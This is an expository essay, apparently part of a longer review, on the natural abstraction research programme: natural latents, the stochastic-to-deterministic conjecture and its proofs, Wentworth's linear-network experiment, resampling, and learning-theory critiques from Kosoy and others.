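Redundancy has two versions, and Wentworth and Lorell took more than a year to settle how they are related. The deterministic version, used so far, requires each chunk to determine the latent. The stochastic version requires only that either chunk give an observer as much information about the latent as both together, though she may still be unsure of its value.

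A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists") gave an everyday example. On a cold morning, your mirror may fog and you may get goose pimples, and the temperature explains why the two go together. If checking your skin gives you no more information about the temperature once you have seen the mirror, then the temperature is a stochastic natural latent. You still don't know the exact temperature, because the mirror fogs at many temperatures. The deterministic latent is coarser, something like whether it is cold enough to fog the mirror. Another reader pointed out that the example works only if goose pimples start at about the same temperature as fog.

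Stochastic latents are easier to test for in data, since the test is only whether each of three variables mediates between the other two, but deterministic latents give better theorems. In an earlier version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell could guarantee only that Alice's latent was a stochastic function of Bob's, meaning that Bob's latent gave as much information about Alice's as the observations could. They later called that version mediocre and complained of an ugly caveat throughout. If every stochastic natural latent came with a deterministic one of similar quality, they could use the cleaner definition without losing anything.

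If an exact stochastic latent exists, so does a deterministic one, because the two can differ only by added noise, which an observer can strip off. The approximate case was much harder. John Wentworth and David Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025 and announced their own that August. Their proof starts from a stochastic latent and redraws its value using only one of the chunks, so that one of the redundancy conditions holds exactly. It then looks for a Pareto-optimal latent, meaning one where reducing any one error would raise another. They argued that in such a latent, any two values that could give rise to the same observation in that chunk must make identical predictions about the chunk. Merging those values leaves a latent that the chunk determines. The proof doesn't construct the Pareto-optimal latent, though they thought one could find it by improving the starting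 latent step by step.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in the proof, and Wentworth and Lorell could not repair it. By then, relying on the proof, they had written the September 2025 paper in terms of deterministic latents. The paper's theorems do not depend on the failed result and still hold, but it is no longer assured that the cleaner, deterministic definition covers every case that the stochastic one does.

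Lorell announced a new proof on 11 August 2026, after about a month of work with AI models. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and described it as unfit for human reading. It proves that there is a constant C, the same for every distribution over two finite observables, such that for any stochastic latent, some deterministic latent has at most C times the total error. The total error is the sum of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors. Another researcher had already written a formal statement of the conjecture independently, and the proof settled that version too, which lowers the risk that the AI models had proved something subtly different from the intended claim.

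The first proven value of C was 1,771, compared with 9 in the failed proof. Lorell's numerical experiments suggested that the true value is around 2. In the following weeks, he and others lowered the proven value to 698 and then to 96, again with AI models doing much of the work. One contributor reported that C cannot be below about 1.95. The same contributor extended the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on their number.

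Whether the theorem is useful in a given case depends on the size of C. For Carol's coin, the exact bias is a stochastic latent with no mediation error and about half a bit of error on each redundancy condition, because doubling the data always narrows an estimate by the same proportion. Its total error is about 1 bit. The fifteen bands make a deterministic latent with a total error of about 1.3 bits, which is close. But when C is 1,771, the theorem guarantees only that some deterministic latent has a total error of at most about 1,771 bits, while an empty summary has a total error of 3.9 bits. The theorem then improves on the empty summary only if the stochastic errors add up to less than about 0.002 bits. That threshold rises to about 0.04 bits if C is 96, and to nearly 2 bits if C is 2.

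The theorem bounds the sum of the errors. A natural stronger version, which would bound each error separately, is false. Let X1 be a fair coin flip and X2 a slightly unreliable copy of it. Consider a stochastic latent that reveals X1 one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. It mediates slightly better than an empty summary does, with a tiny redundancy error. Any deterministic latent that mediates at least as well has a hundred times that redundancy error, and making the revelations rarer raises the ratio without limit. The gap arises because only a stochastic latent can mix revealing X1 with staying blank in any proportion.

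The new proof isn't constructive either, and Lorell lists a constructive one among his next goals. For finite observables, one could in principle try every deterministic latent and keep the best, but even two observables with four values each allow about ten billion candidates. One contributor, who had used a lot of AI time on the problem, doubted that it mattered much to the wider programme compared with other open questions. That seems fair, because the result simplifies the definitions but doesn't provide a method for finding a latent.

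### What the guarantee takes for granted

Finding one is also outside the scope of the translation theorem, which begins at a point that a real learner would have to reach first. It takes for granted that:

- The joint distribution of X1 and X2 is already in each agent's possession. How many observations it took to get there doesn't enter into the theorem.
- Alice and Bob agree on that distribution. The paper allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but states the agreement itself as an exact equality. They may disagree about anything else.
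- They divide the data in the same way. Take ten years of temperature records from ten towns. If each chunk is a town, what the chunks share is the weather of particular years, such as one bitter January. If each chunk is a year, what they share is the climate of each town. Two agents with the same records and different chunks could end up with different natural latents, both correct.
- Each agent's latents account for all the dependence between the chunks.

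The theorem puts no limit on computing time or memory, so neither appears in the list. It applies even to an agent who could not evaluate her own latent in any practical amount of time.

The theorem does not prove that a natural latent exists. Three flips of a coin have none, and Wentworth and Lorell say that other distributions may also lack one, even an approximate one within a chosen error. They suggest that two agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those. The agents must still do what Wentworth and Lorell call "the hard work" of matching each word to a latent and each latent to the things it summarises.

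## The research programme's case that discovery is feasible

Wentworth claims that latents are easy to find in our world, though not necessarily in every possible one. Objects directly affect only what is near them, so information about an object has to pass through everything in between to reach a distant place, and noise destroys most of it on the way. Little information survives, but copies of it turn up in many places, so an agent with little memory and time has many chances to pick it up. On this view, a theorem that finding summaries is hard in the worst case matters only if our world is one of the hard cases.

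Part of his evidence is that science works. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis Project Intro*, his April 2021 plan, he imagined early scientists trying to predict the speed of a sled on a slope. The slope's angle and the sled's weight and shape might matter, but so might a blessing on the hill, the phase of the moon or the position of any star. In practice about a dozen variables out of billions are enough, and he thinks the same holds across the sciences. One commenter replied that the social sciences are a notable exception. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because a field that needs more than a handful of variables may never become much of a science.

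The rest of the evidence is that children learn words from a handful of examples. Wentworth explains this by proposing that natural abstractions are nearly discrete, meaning that no other natural abstraction lies arbitrarily close to "snow", so a few examples are enough to single it out. The uniqueness theorem supports this for a fixed pair of chunks. But slightly different chunks could have slightly different latents, and nobody has proved that the space of all natural abstractions has gaps.

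He also argues that an agent can use a summary without computing it, and can go on learning about it. For example, people refer to dogs without knowing the dog genome, and they kept calling the same things trees after microscopes revealed that wood consists of cells. If he is right, a bounded agent only has to single out the right latent and can fill in the details later.

### Why the general problem is hard

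Wentworth's *Background*, also from April 2021, describes the problem of computing natural abstractions from a complete model of the world. This means working out which states of one part of the world lead to the same predictions about another part. He called this #P-hard in general.

A lamp with a switch shows where the difficulty comes from. The lamp never lights when the switch is off. When it is on, a machine tosses five hundred coins and lights the lamp if the result satisfies a long list of rules, such as "coin 3 is heads, or coin 17 is tails, or coin 40 is heads". The switch therefore affects the lamp's chance of lighting only if at least one of the 2^500 possible results satisfies every rule. Deciding whether "on" and "off" belong in the same summary requires deciding whether such a result exists, which is NP-hard in general. Computing the exact probability that the lamp lights requires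 counting all such results, which is #P-hard.

Wentworth pointed out that the problem can be hard in general and still be tractable in most practical cases. He took the hardness as a reason to use approximations from the start. He wanted algorithms that worked on a reasonable variety of realistic systems, even if they weren't fully general or arbitrarily precise.

### The linear experiment

He began with linear-Gaussian systems, in which each variable is a weighted sum of the variables that feed into it, plus its own random noise that follows a bell curve. He pictured such a system as a solid object in a heat bath, whose small pieces push elastically on their neighbours while thermal noise jostles them.

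To build the network, he scattered 50,000 points on a plane and joined neighbouring points into triangles. Each point is a variable, and each line between two points is an arrow with a random weight. Most pairs of points are many steps apart, as in physical space. He then picked three neighbourhoods of roughly 110 variables each and coloured them green, red and purple. He wanted to find out how much of the green neighbourhood an observer needs to know to predict the red one.

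In a linear-Gaussian system, standard matrix arithmetic is enough to answer this. The covariance of two variables measures how strongly they vary together. A singular value decomposition of the table of covariances between the green and red variables finds the weighted sum of green variables and the weighted sum of red variables that vary together most strongly, then the next strongest pair, and so on. The strength of each pair is its singular value, and the number of singular values above zero is the number of figures a summary needs.

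A network of this kind has fewer than 150,000 arrows, and computing the covariances between two neighbourhoods takes under a billion multiplications, or about a second on a laptop. If the variables were yes-or-no and depended on one another in arbitrary ways, the brute-force method would have to sum up to 2^50,000 cases.

These are the eight largest singular values from Wentworth's run:

| Rank | Green and red | Green and purple |
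|---|---|---|
| 1 | 599,000 | 750,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 122 | 58,800,000,000 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 251,000,000 |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 2,239 |
| 5 | 0.00020 | 14.6 |
| 6 | 0.000011 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.0000053 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.0000000005 | 0.018 |

Wentworth counted at most seven non-zero values for green and red and at most eight for green and purple. He thought the true figure was probably about three in both cases, because rounding errors swamp anything smaller than about a hundred-millionth of the largest value. So about three numbers are enough to summarise what over a hundred green variables imply about a distant neighbourhood. The summary was also much the same for red and purple. The two strongest green directions in the red comparison matched the two strongest in the purple comparison, with correlations of about .996.

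Everything that leaves a neighbourhood has to cross its edge, so Wentworth tested whether the summary was just that edge. He widened a neighbourhood step by step, and the number of variables on its edge grew while the size of the summary stayed flat. Other runs gave similar results, with summaries of two to five numbers. The main exceptions came when the program happened to pick neighbourhoods that were very close together or overlapped.

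He also tried networks without geometry, in which arrows join points at random and almost every point is a few steps from every other. The summaries grew to about 10 or 12 numbers and matched across neighbourhoods only some of the time, though he had expected worse results. He considers such networks a poor model of physical systems, and says that even social networks and the chemistry of cells are much more clustered.

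### How much the experiment supports

Wentworth's count of three depends on his cutoff. A cutoff at a millionth of the largest value would give a summary of two numbers for red and three for purple, while a cutoff at a ten-billionth would give five for red and four for purple. He sets the cutoff where the arithmetic stops being reliable, but smaller values could still carry information. In the purple comparison he discounts a value of 2,239 as probable rounding error, while in the red comparison he keeps a value of 122.

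Distance alone makes the values spread out like this. Suppose two signals leave a source with equal strength, and each step keeps 90 per cent of one and 50 per cent of the other. After 31 steps the weaker signal is just over a hundred-millionth as strong as the stronger one, and after 32 steps it is just under. The count drops from two to one, though nothing special happens at that step. A commenter on Wentworth's plan had suggested the better question of how much more an observer can predict with each extra number in the summary. The gains might shrink without ever reaching zero, leaving no obvious place to stop adding numbers.

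A more serious problem is that covariance depends on the scale of the variables. Recording a quantity in millimetres instead of kilometres makes its covariances a million times larger, though it carries no more information. Suppose we take two readings in each of two neighbourhoods and pair them across the neighbourhoods. One pair varies widely but is half noise, with a correlation of 0.5. The other varies very little but has a correlation of 0.9999. The noisy pair shares about 0.2 bits of information and the precise pair about 6 bits, but the noisy pair can easily have a covariance ten billion times larger, in which case Wentworth's rule discards the precise pair.

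The scale also affects which summary the method finds. Wentworth uses the weights in each singular direction as the weights of the summary. Suppose the green neighbourhood has two gauges. The first reads a signal plus heavy interference, and the second reads only the interference. If the red neighbourhood receives only the signal, the second gauge has no covariance with it and gets no weight. But the right summary is the first gauge's reading minus the second's, which recovers the signal exactly.

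The standard remedy, canonical correlation analysis, first rescales each neighbourhood by its own internal covariances. This would not change the exact number of non-zero values, but it might change the approximate count and the match between directions. Two directions with a correlation of .996 differ by about 9 per cent of their length, and the rescaling can magnify that difference. Rerunning the experiment this way would take little effort and would better test whether the summary is the same from different places.

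Wentworth chose the weights as well. With low weights, noise wipes out everything over a distance, and with high weights the whole system moves together as one giant component. Summaries are small for trivial reasons in both cases, so he set the weights at the boundary between them, arguing that a system with small summaries there should have them everywhere. That seems reasonable for networks that differ only in the size of their weights. But the largest value in the red comparison is about 4,900 times the next, which looks a lot like the trivial case of one giant component.

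Despite these doubts, both comparisons leave at most eight directions out of over a hundred, so the experiment is decent evidence that long-range summaries are small in this kind of system. It is almost no evidence about human concepts because, as another commenter noted, people have no concepts for parts of a random linear network.

### Chaos

Wentworth planned to build up from linear systems to more realistic ones. He would treat a complicated system as roughly linear within each small region and use what he found there to guide the theory. In September 2021, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he reported that this plan had run "straight into a brick wall".

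The obstacle was chaos, the tendency of tiny differences to grow until they dominate. Wentworth thinks chaos is a main reason natural abstractions exist, because they are the information that chaos leaves intact. So any useful method has to work out which information chaos destroys, and a small region doesn't contain enough information to show this.

A local approximation can miss whether a system loses information. If a point on an endless line doubles its distance from zero at every step, no information is lost, because anyone who sees the point later can recover its start by halving the distance once for each step. Suppose instead that the point is on a circular track and doubles its distance from the starting line at every step, lapping the track as needed. After fifty steps, any final position is compatible with 2^50 evenly spaced starting positions, so it doesn't reveal even which half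 of the track the point started on. Within any short stretch, the two rules are identical, since nearby points move twice as far apart at each step. They differ only in whether the points eventually come back round.

The linear method still works on systems with small noise and enough friction to prevent chaos, but the plan to extend it failed.

### Storing a summary and solving for it

The other obstacle was storage space. In Wentworth's example, someone wants to know what the patches of wood in one part of a chair imply about the patches in another. They could write out every possible combination, but the table grows exponentially with the number of patches. With a hundred patches and ten possible states for each, it has 10^100 rows. Limiting the method to small systems doesn't solve the problem, because abstraction is about large ones.

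He took encouragement from the brain, which has no room for tables of that size but stores all the abstractions people use, so more compact ways to store them presumably exist. This is a good argument that compact storage is possible, but a weaker one that the summaries can be found, since each brain starts from what evolution built and then learns for years. It also covers only the abstractions people use, which might be the ones that happen to be easy to store.

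So he turned to conserved quantities and exponential families, which physicists already use for chaotic systems. This eventually led him to the Telephone Theorem. He had worked out early on that only deterministic constraints conserve information perfectly, but he was interested in probabilistic systems, so he decided this was a dead end and dropped it for two and a half months.

He was most excited that the theorem changed the kind of calculation needed. Computing a distribution at a distance requires adding up probabilities over all the noise in between, which is the #P-hard part. Finding a deterministic constraint instead requires solving equations for two functions, f and g, such that f(X) always equals g(Y). He called this "not exactly easy, in general", but much more tractable. The functions also store the result compactly.

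For example, an observer watches two carts collide on a frictionless track. One cart has twice the mass of the other, but she doesn't know that. The lighter cart approaches at 3 metres per second, hits the heavier one, which is at rest, and bounces back at 1 metre per second, while the heavier cart moves off at 2. She guesses that some weighted sum of the two velocities stays the same. If the weights are a for the lighter cart and b for the heavier, then 3a = −a + 2b, so b = 2a. She has found the conservation of momentum and the ratio of the masses without calculating any probabilities. If she tries the squares of the velocities instead, she gets 9a = a + 4b, so again b = 2a, and she has found the conservation of energy.

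But she has to guess the right kind of function. If she cubes the velocities, the same collision gives 27a = −a + 8b, so b = 3.5a, which fits just as well until she watches another collision. Suppose the heavy cart hits the light one at 3 metres per second, slows to 1, and sends the light cart off at 4. Momentum and energy still balance with b = 2a, but the cubes now give b ≈ 2.5a. Checking a guess is quick, but finding the right one is hard because there are endlessly many functions to try. Some constraints, like the one between the dice machine's encrypted reports, are infeasible to find by any known method.

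By then Wentworth had a conjecture about the general form of the functions. He would start from a reference distribution in which distant parts of the world are independent, and multiply it by an exponential term containing a sum of features. Each feature would depend only on a small local patch, and the sum would account for everything that distant parts have in common. He had only rough arguments for this and no proof, but he felt "very close" to the first big milestone, a program that would take a low-level simulation of a system and output its natural abstractions.

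### The pragmascope

That program did not yet exist in 2022, when Wentworth described a more ambitious version and called it a pragmascope, from the Greek *pragma*, meaning a thing or object. In his 2021 plan, he had called it a thermometer for abstractions.

He thinks a thermometer is useful because, when two things touch, the one with the higher reading cools down and the other warms up, whatever they are made of. If heat instead always flowed from red things to blue, from blue to green, and from green back to red, no single number would predict its direction. For the pragmascope, the equivalent fact would be that different minds converge on the same summaries. If they don't, the device has nothing consistent to measure.

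The pragmascope would take a trained system, such as a neural network, and perhaps its environment, and output the system's internal summaries in some standard form. Researchers could then compare these with the summaries from a different system trained on the same environment. Wentworth didn't yet know what the standard form should be. He expected early work to skip that problem and translate one network's concepts into another's. His own first attempts on small image networks had mixed results.

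He said at the time that the core theory of natural abstractions was "80% nailed down" and that what remained was mostly putting it into practice. That looks too optimistic now. Soares's review and the search for a replacement for the Telephone Theorem came the following year, and the natural latent conditions also came later.

In the 2022 AXRP interview, Wentworth distinguished mathematical abstractions, such as information or agency, from physical ones, such as a water bottle. Someone with a full theory of abstraction could in principle work out the mathematical ones with no further input, but he thought she might still need a lot of data and prior knowledge about our world to find the physical ones. A bottle's position and orientation take only six numbers to describe, despite its trillions upon trillions of particles, but no one could learn from the theory alone that the world contains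 bottles.

A commenter on the 2021 plan raised a different worry. He argued that much of science consists of learning the right abstractions from data, so a practical algorithm that provably learned all of them would be "a hop and a skip away from a superintelligent AGI". This is a strong reason to doubt that a fully general pragmascope is a modest engineering project, but a weaker objection to a tool that extracts summaries from a network that has already learned them.

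### Resampling

The programme's most concrete method for calculating a latent is resampling. The early version, which Soares questioned, repeatedly redraws one variable at a time. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* illustrates it with the genomes of one species. A redrawn genome will match the others wherever they all agree, and if about 10 per cent of them carry a mutation, it will have that mutation with about 10 per cent probability.

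With a finite number of genomes, though, the share carrying the mutation drifts randomly, as the share of heads does for 1,000 resampled coins. Biologists call this genetic drift. Wentworth and Lorell's later version avoids the problem by resampling only once. It replaces every chunk at the same time, drawing each replacement from that chunk's distribution given all the other original chunks. The set of replacements, called X′ ("X prime"), is the latent.

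Suppose the chunks are three batches of 500 rolls of one biased die. To replace a batch, an observer estimates the bias from the other two, draws a value from the range still plausible, and generates 500 new rolls with that bias. The new rolls share only their bias with the old ones, so the bias is all an observer can learn about the original data from X′.

In 2023 Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that if any approximate natural latent exists, X′ is one. In June 2024, in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, they proved this for three or more chunks when any single chunk gives nearly all the available information about the latent. In that case, if some latent has a mediation error of ε₁ and a redundancy error of ε₂, both errors of X′ are at most 9ε₁ + 7ε₂. Wentworth has since said that the remaining case, in which it takes all but one of the chunks to determine the latent, is open.

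The proof starts from the fact that a replacement chunk has exactly the same statistical relationship to the other original chunks as the chunk it replaced. So if X′ is redundant, it also mediates about as well, and only redundancy is left to prove. Wentworth and Lorell prove it using the good latent they have assumed to exist. Any one chunk nearly determines this latent, and the latent accounts for nearly everything the chunks have in common, including what they have in common with X′. So any one chunk also gives nearly everything there is to know about X′.

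One test of the method used 24 noisy measurements of a single quantity, with noise half as large as the quantity's typical variation. The quantity itself mediates perfectly and has a redundancy error of 2.139 bits. Resampling, which used only the distribution of the measurements, gave a latent with a mediation error of 0.001 bits and a redundancy error of 2.131 bits, so it was as good as the true quantity. The theorem's bound would have allowed about 15 bits of error.

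But 2.1 bits is a large error here, because all 24 measurements together give only about 3.3 bits of information about the quantity, and a single one gives about 1.2. The quantity is therefore a poor natural latent when each measurement is its own chunk. Pooling the measurements into three chunks of eight would reduce the redundancy error to about 0.8 bits. Taking more measurements would hardly reduce it further, because the full data would still give about 0.8 bits more than a third of it does. The test also rules out only perfect mediators with a redundancy error below about 0.3 bits, so one with an error between 0.3 and 2.1 bits might still exist.

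Resampling has two further limitations as a way to discover abstractions. First, drawing a replacement for one chunk requires its distribution given all the others, which is the #P-hard calculation again. It is easy for dice and bell curves but infeasible for the lamp with five hundred coins. Second, X′ is as big as the data, since 1,500 rolls go in and 1,500 come out. It contains the bias, but someone who wants the bias as five numbers still has to extract it.

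### Proposals since 2025

In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell tried a different kind of resampling, meant to work for two chunks. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, they redrew the latent instead of the data, using only one of the chunks, and claimed that the result would still be nearly redundant. Gillen and Harwood found this step invalid. Lorell then proved a version that measures error by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is related to the Kullback-Leibler divergence but never exceeds one bit. The 2024 theorem doesn't depend on the faulty step.

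*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* also suggests searching real data for three variables that each mediate between the other two, then computing the deterministic constraint between them. For a dataset with 1,000 variables, this means testing about 166 million triples, which a computer can manage if each variable has only a few values. The search must also check that the variables are related, because three unrelated ones pass the test trivially.

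The search gets much bigger if a chunk can be any group of variables, since 1,000 variables have 2^1000 possible groups. Wentworth argues that an agent doesn't have to choose among all of them. Its eyes and hands are each in one place at a time, so its data arrive already divided into small regions of space and time, and he expects this to mostly settle which groups count as chunks. This is plausible for sight and touch, but it is less clear what the regions would be for an agent that learns from text.

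The researchers also tried a direct numerical search, adjusting latents to reduce the latents' errors. The results often lacked the simple structure that their 2025 proof relied on, and when the structure appeared, the researchers didn't notice it until they knew to look for it.

### Where each claim stands

| Standing | Claim | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Finding summaries is #P-hard in general | Covers worst cases, and many real systems may be easier |
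| Proved | Resampling gives a latent whose errors are within fixed multiples of the best one's | Needs three or more chunks, strong redundancy and a known distribution, and puts no limit on computing time |
| Shown in a special case | Long-range summaries are small and cheap to compute | One family of linear networks, with chosen weights and unscaled covariances |
| Shown in a special case | Resampling recovers a latent as good as the known one | 24 bell-curve measurements of one quantity |
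| Hoped for | Solving for constraints is feasible in chaotic systems | Needs the right family of functions to search |
| Hoped for | A program can read the natural abstractions out of any simulation or trained network | Assumes that different systems converge, and has no agreed output format |
| Hoped for | The brain's compact encodings are the summaries that the theory describes | Rests on everyday evidence about people |

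## The objection from learning theory

None of the theorems includes a learner, meaning something that starts out ignorant and has to find the summary from limited data. Wentworth's linear experiment doesn't include one either, since he built the network himself and calculated the summaries from its known weights. Some critics consider this the main gap in the programme, because its boldest claim is about what different minds learn.

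Vanessa Kosoy has made this objection most forcefully. She directs AI research at ALTER, where her group applies learning theory to AI alignment, and is doing a PhD on the subject at the Technion in Israel. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how much data and computation a learner needs for a given kind of problem.

### Kosoy's challenge

Kosoy raised the objection in 2022, in the comments on Wentworth's pragmascope proposal, in which he estimated that the core theory was 80 per cent complete. She asked which articles contained the 80 per cent. Wentworth listed the Telephone Theorem, resampling, chaos and "maxent", his conjecture that abstractions lead to exponential families. Within a year he told reviewers that his proof of the maxent result was wrong, and that the result itself had an 80 per cent chance of being wrong.

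Her larger point was that nobody had proved that abstraction, as Wentworth defines it, is essential to learning. She said a proof should use Wentworth's formalism to build hypothesis classes, which are the sets of possible worlds a learner is prepared to consider. It should show that a learner can find the right member of a class from a reasonable number of observations, and preferably in a reasonable number of computing steps. It should also show that doing as well is impossible without every piece that Wentworth considers important.

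A robot in a room with 30 lamps and 30 switches illustrates the kind of result she wanted. The most general way to learn the room is to treat each combination of lit and unlit lamps as a separate situation and try every switch in each one. There are about a billion combinations, so the robot has about 32 billion flips to try. But if its hypothesis class contains only rooms where each switch controls one lamp and nothing else, 30 flips are enough.

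The natural latent conditions came later, but they make the test easier to state. Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no sensors respond to one hidden cause with two states. If the cause mediates between the sensors, 2,001 numbers are enough to describe the whole distribution: the probability of the first state, and each sensor's chance of reading "yes" in each state. Without mediation, the description can take 2^1000 − 1 numbers. Mediation clearly helps, but statisticians were using models with hidden causes long before Wentworth. He and Lorell add redundancy, so a theorem of Kosoy's kind would have to show that redundancy makes learning easier still.

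### The prior she is looking for

A prior is the set of probabilities a learner gives to its hypotheses before seeing any data. Kosoy believes that the minds in question all look like learning algorithms for a fairly specific type of prior. She doesn't know what this type is, only that it must be both very rich and efficiently learnable. The priors theorists already know are strong in one of these properties but weak in the other.

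One of her examples is a Markov decision process with a small number of states. Such a process models the world as a list of situations, a list of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. The robot's general method uses a model of this kind. A learner can master a small one by trying everything, but a short list of situations can't describe even a room with 30 lamps.

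The other example is the Solomonoff prior, which counts every computer program as a hypothesis about the data, so it covers every pattern a computer could generate. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Kosoy calls it intractable both computationally and statistically. No program can calculate it exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually stop. The statistical problem is clearest for an agent that has to act. Suppose a safe opens only for one 50-bit code. A program that describes the safe is only a little longer than the code, so the prior gives safes like this, taken together, non-negligible weight. But an agent would need about 560 trillion guesses on average to open the safe, which would take nearly 18 million years at one guess a second.

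Kosoy also set an easier test. If Wentworth's formalism led to priors closer to her ideal than the known ones, she would take that as evidence that he was going in the right direction.

### Learnable is not the same as convergent

The reply in the thread was that Kosoy had asked "entirely the wrong question". Even if one learner can find a summary efficiently, other learners may find a different one. The Pacific navigators' reference islands and the anthropologists' charts are both learnable, but neither group came up with the other's method. Also, a class may be too hard to learn in full and still have a part that many minds converge on, and general facts about the class would then apply to what those minds learned. On this view, the right question is whether abstraction in Wentworth's sense is instrumentally convergent, meaning useful to nearly any mind whatever its goals. Experiments with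 the pragmascope would answer this, and proofs would probably follow soon after.

Both points are correct, but they don't fully answer the objection. If many minds converge on a summary, each must have got it from the data it had, in the time it had. Evolution may have built in some summaries, but it also had limited time and data. So convergence requires learnability, at least in the cases that minds actually meet, even though learnability doesn't guarantee convergence. If someone proved that no bounded agent could learn a certain natural latent, bounded agents could not converge on it.

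Kosoy's demand that no other formalism should do as well is harder to defend, because Wentworth could be right about what minds learn even if a rival theory gave equally good guarantees. He still needs an argument for his own version, though. Another participant suggested that minds must abstract because the world is far too big to simulate in full. Wentworth answered that this might show that some kind of abstraction is needed without establishing his whole formalism.

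Kosoy replied that she didn't know what "convergent" meant here. She asked how anyone would check for convergence in three learners, and whether the question could be stated rigorously for each. The first learner considers all Markov decision processes of a certain size. The second considers a family of them with low eluder dimension, which roughly means that the learner can make only a few badly wrong predictions before it works out which world it is in. The third is AIXI, an idealised agent that starts from the Solomonoff prior and plans perfectly.

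The later theorem about Alice and Bob partly answers her objection by stating exactly what it means for one agent's latent to be a function of another's. But the theorem applies to finished models, and her three learners show how much that leaves out. The first is given its list of states, so it never has to choose a summary. AIXI keeps every program that fits the data, so it has no single model with latents to compare with Alice's. It also remembers everything it has observed, and that memory alone satisfies the theorem's conditions.

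Wentworth's account of which minds he means would probably exclude AIXI. He expects convergence among "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", meaning systems with many parts working in parallel that a process such as evolution or gradient descent has improved in small steps. This description is narrower than "any mind" and covers brains and neural networks, but a theorem would need a formal definition. One reader complained that the hypothesis is usually about "most" cognitive systems, which lets its defenders dismiss any two systems that fail to share an abstraction as exceptions.

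A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* thinks that natural abstractions make sense only within a stated frame of reference, and that the idea doesn't need the extra claim of redundancy. AI systems trained in a small world like chess would probably share many representations. If the commenter is right about the frame of reference, a convergence theorem would have to specify the learners' environment as well as the kind of learner.

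### What the 2023 review found missing

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of the programme in 2023, after checking their understanding with Wentworth. They thought natural abstractions were an important direction for alignment and that the work had made real conceptual progress. But they didn't accept that 80 per cent of the core theory was finished, and several of the gaps they found concern whether anyone can discover an abstraction.

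One gap was that the theorems don't cover how a mind encodes its abstractions. The reviewers' example is a scrambling rule that is easy to apply and practically impossible to undo, which raises the same problem as the dice machine's encrypted reports. When people say two minds have the same abstractions, they mean that translating between the two sets of abstractions is fairly easy, and ordinary information theory can't express that. Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, has a version of the hypothesis that covers the circuits inside the networks as well as the information they contain. Some researchers have developed a form of information theory that accounts for limited computing power, and the reviewers thought Wentworth's results might carry over to it, though possibly only after a lot of work.

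Wentworth agreed completely and said he had worked mainly on encoding for the past month. Two years later, the translation theorem still did not solve the encoding problem.

Like Soares, the reviewers objected to theorems that hold only in an infinite limit. Someone standing a few feet from a turning gear can use its speed of rotation, but far enough away or long enough afterward, noise has washed that information out. A theory of everyday concepts has to explain what information survives over a few feet, and whether levels of abstraction are separate or blend smoothly into one another. Wentworth agreed with this objection too, and admitted that the finite case had been harder than he expected. Natural latents have since dealt with much of the objection, because two patches of the same gear share its speed whatever happens far away, though the result still depends on the choice of chunks.

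He also conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited" about the claim that distant parts of the world interact through small summaries, which he had once described as more or less proved. Intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as small in practice, which he now thought was arguably false in general.

The third complaint was that there had been few experiments. In April, September and December of 2021, Wentworth had sounded optimistic about testing the hypothesis soon. Almost two years after he announced the project, the reviewers knew of no major test. Wentworth replied that he ran experiments when they helped him find the right answers, and that the details he was unsure of were exactly the ones where it is hard to tell what an experiment measures. He had tried some simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits. In one, he looked for small changes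 to the training data that would shift the settings to which a network is most sensitive, to compare the effects of those changes on a second network. A handful of digits that the network got wrong, or only just got right, dominated the results.

That is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it left the programme with neither a theorem about learning nor a major experiment that could substitute for one. One of the reviewers later wrote that they and Wentworth had turned out to disagree little on the details, but that his writing was still "wildly more optimistic" than the reviewer's own view.

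### Agreeing about the world without sharing concepts

Kosoy liked the review and added to its list of weaknesses. Since the claim is that all minds learn the same abstractions, she wrote, researchers should study the learning process and work out which abstractions are learnable, considering both the data and the computing required.

She also sketched how a convergence theorem might look in her framework. She conjectures that two agents in the same universe with access to similar information will come to hold similar beliefs in the long run, provided they model the universe as a whole, with themselves as one part of it. This fails for agents who reason only from their own point of view, because different points of view produce different biases. Each agent's beliefs go through a sequence of stages as it gets more time, more computing power or longer to think between decisions. For every stage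 that one agent reaches, the other should reach a stage that is comparable in a precise sense, perhaps with an error that shrinks as they learn.

Kosoy herself considers this insufficient. The agents would agree about which world they are in, but their beliefs could still be built in completely different ways, like the biased die and the big neural net that give the same odds. She suggests that a stronger theorem might require translations between the agents' internal representations, such as the programs that encode their beliefs.

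She comes closest to Wentworth here. She thinks that to learn efficiently at all, agents probably need some economical language that builds complicated beliefs out of simple parts. Wentworth's Bayes nets are a candidate for that language. She guesses that they are "not entirely off the mark" and that the real language is somewhat different. If she is right, learning theory could supply the pressure beyond optimality that Wentworth has been looking for, since a learner that encrypts everything it stores would lose the benefit of reusable parts.

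### Natural latents without probabilities

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have the same probability distribution. A later version of natural latents avoids this assumption by using individual strings of data and their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Roughly, a latent is redundant if a very short program can extract it from any one chunk. It mediates if, given the latent, the shortest program that prints all the chunks is about as long as the shortest programs for each chunk combined.

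Kosoy took this as a sign that natural latents are a useful concept and don't just reflect a habit of thinking in Bayes nets. One commenter thinks the algorithmic version also copes better with learning. People's predictions about water changed when they discovered that it is H2O, which breaks the agreement that the ordinary theorem needs, though the concept seems to have stayed the same.

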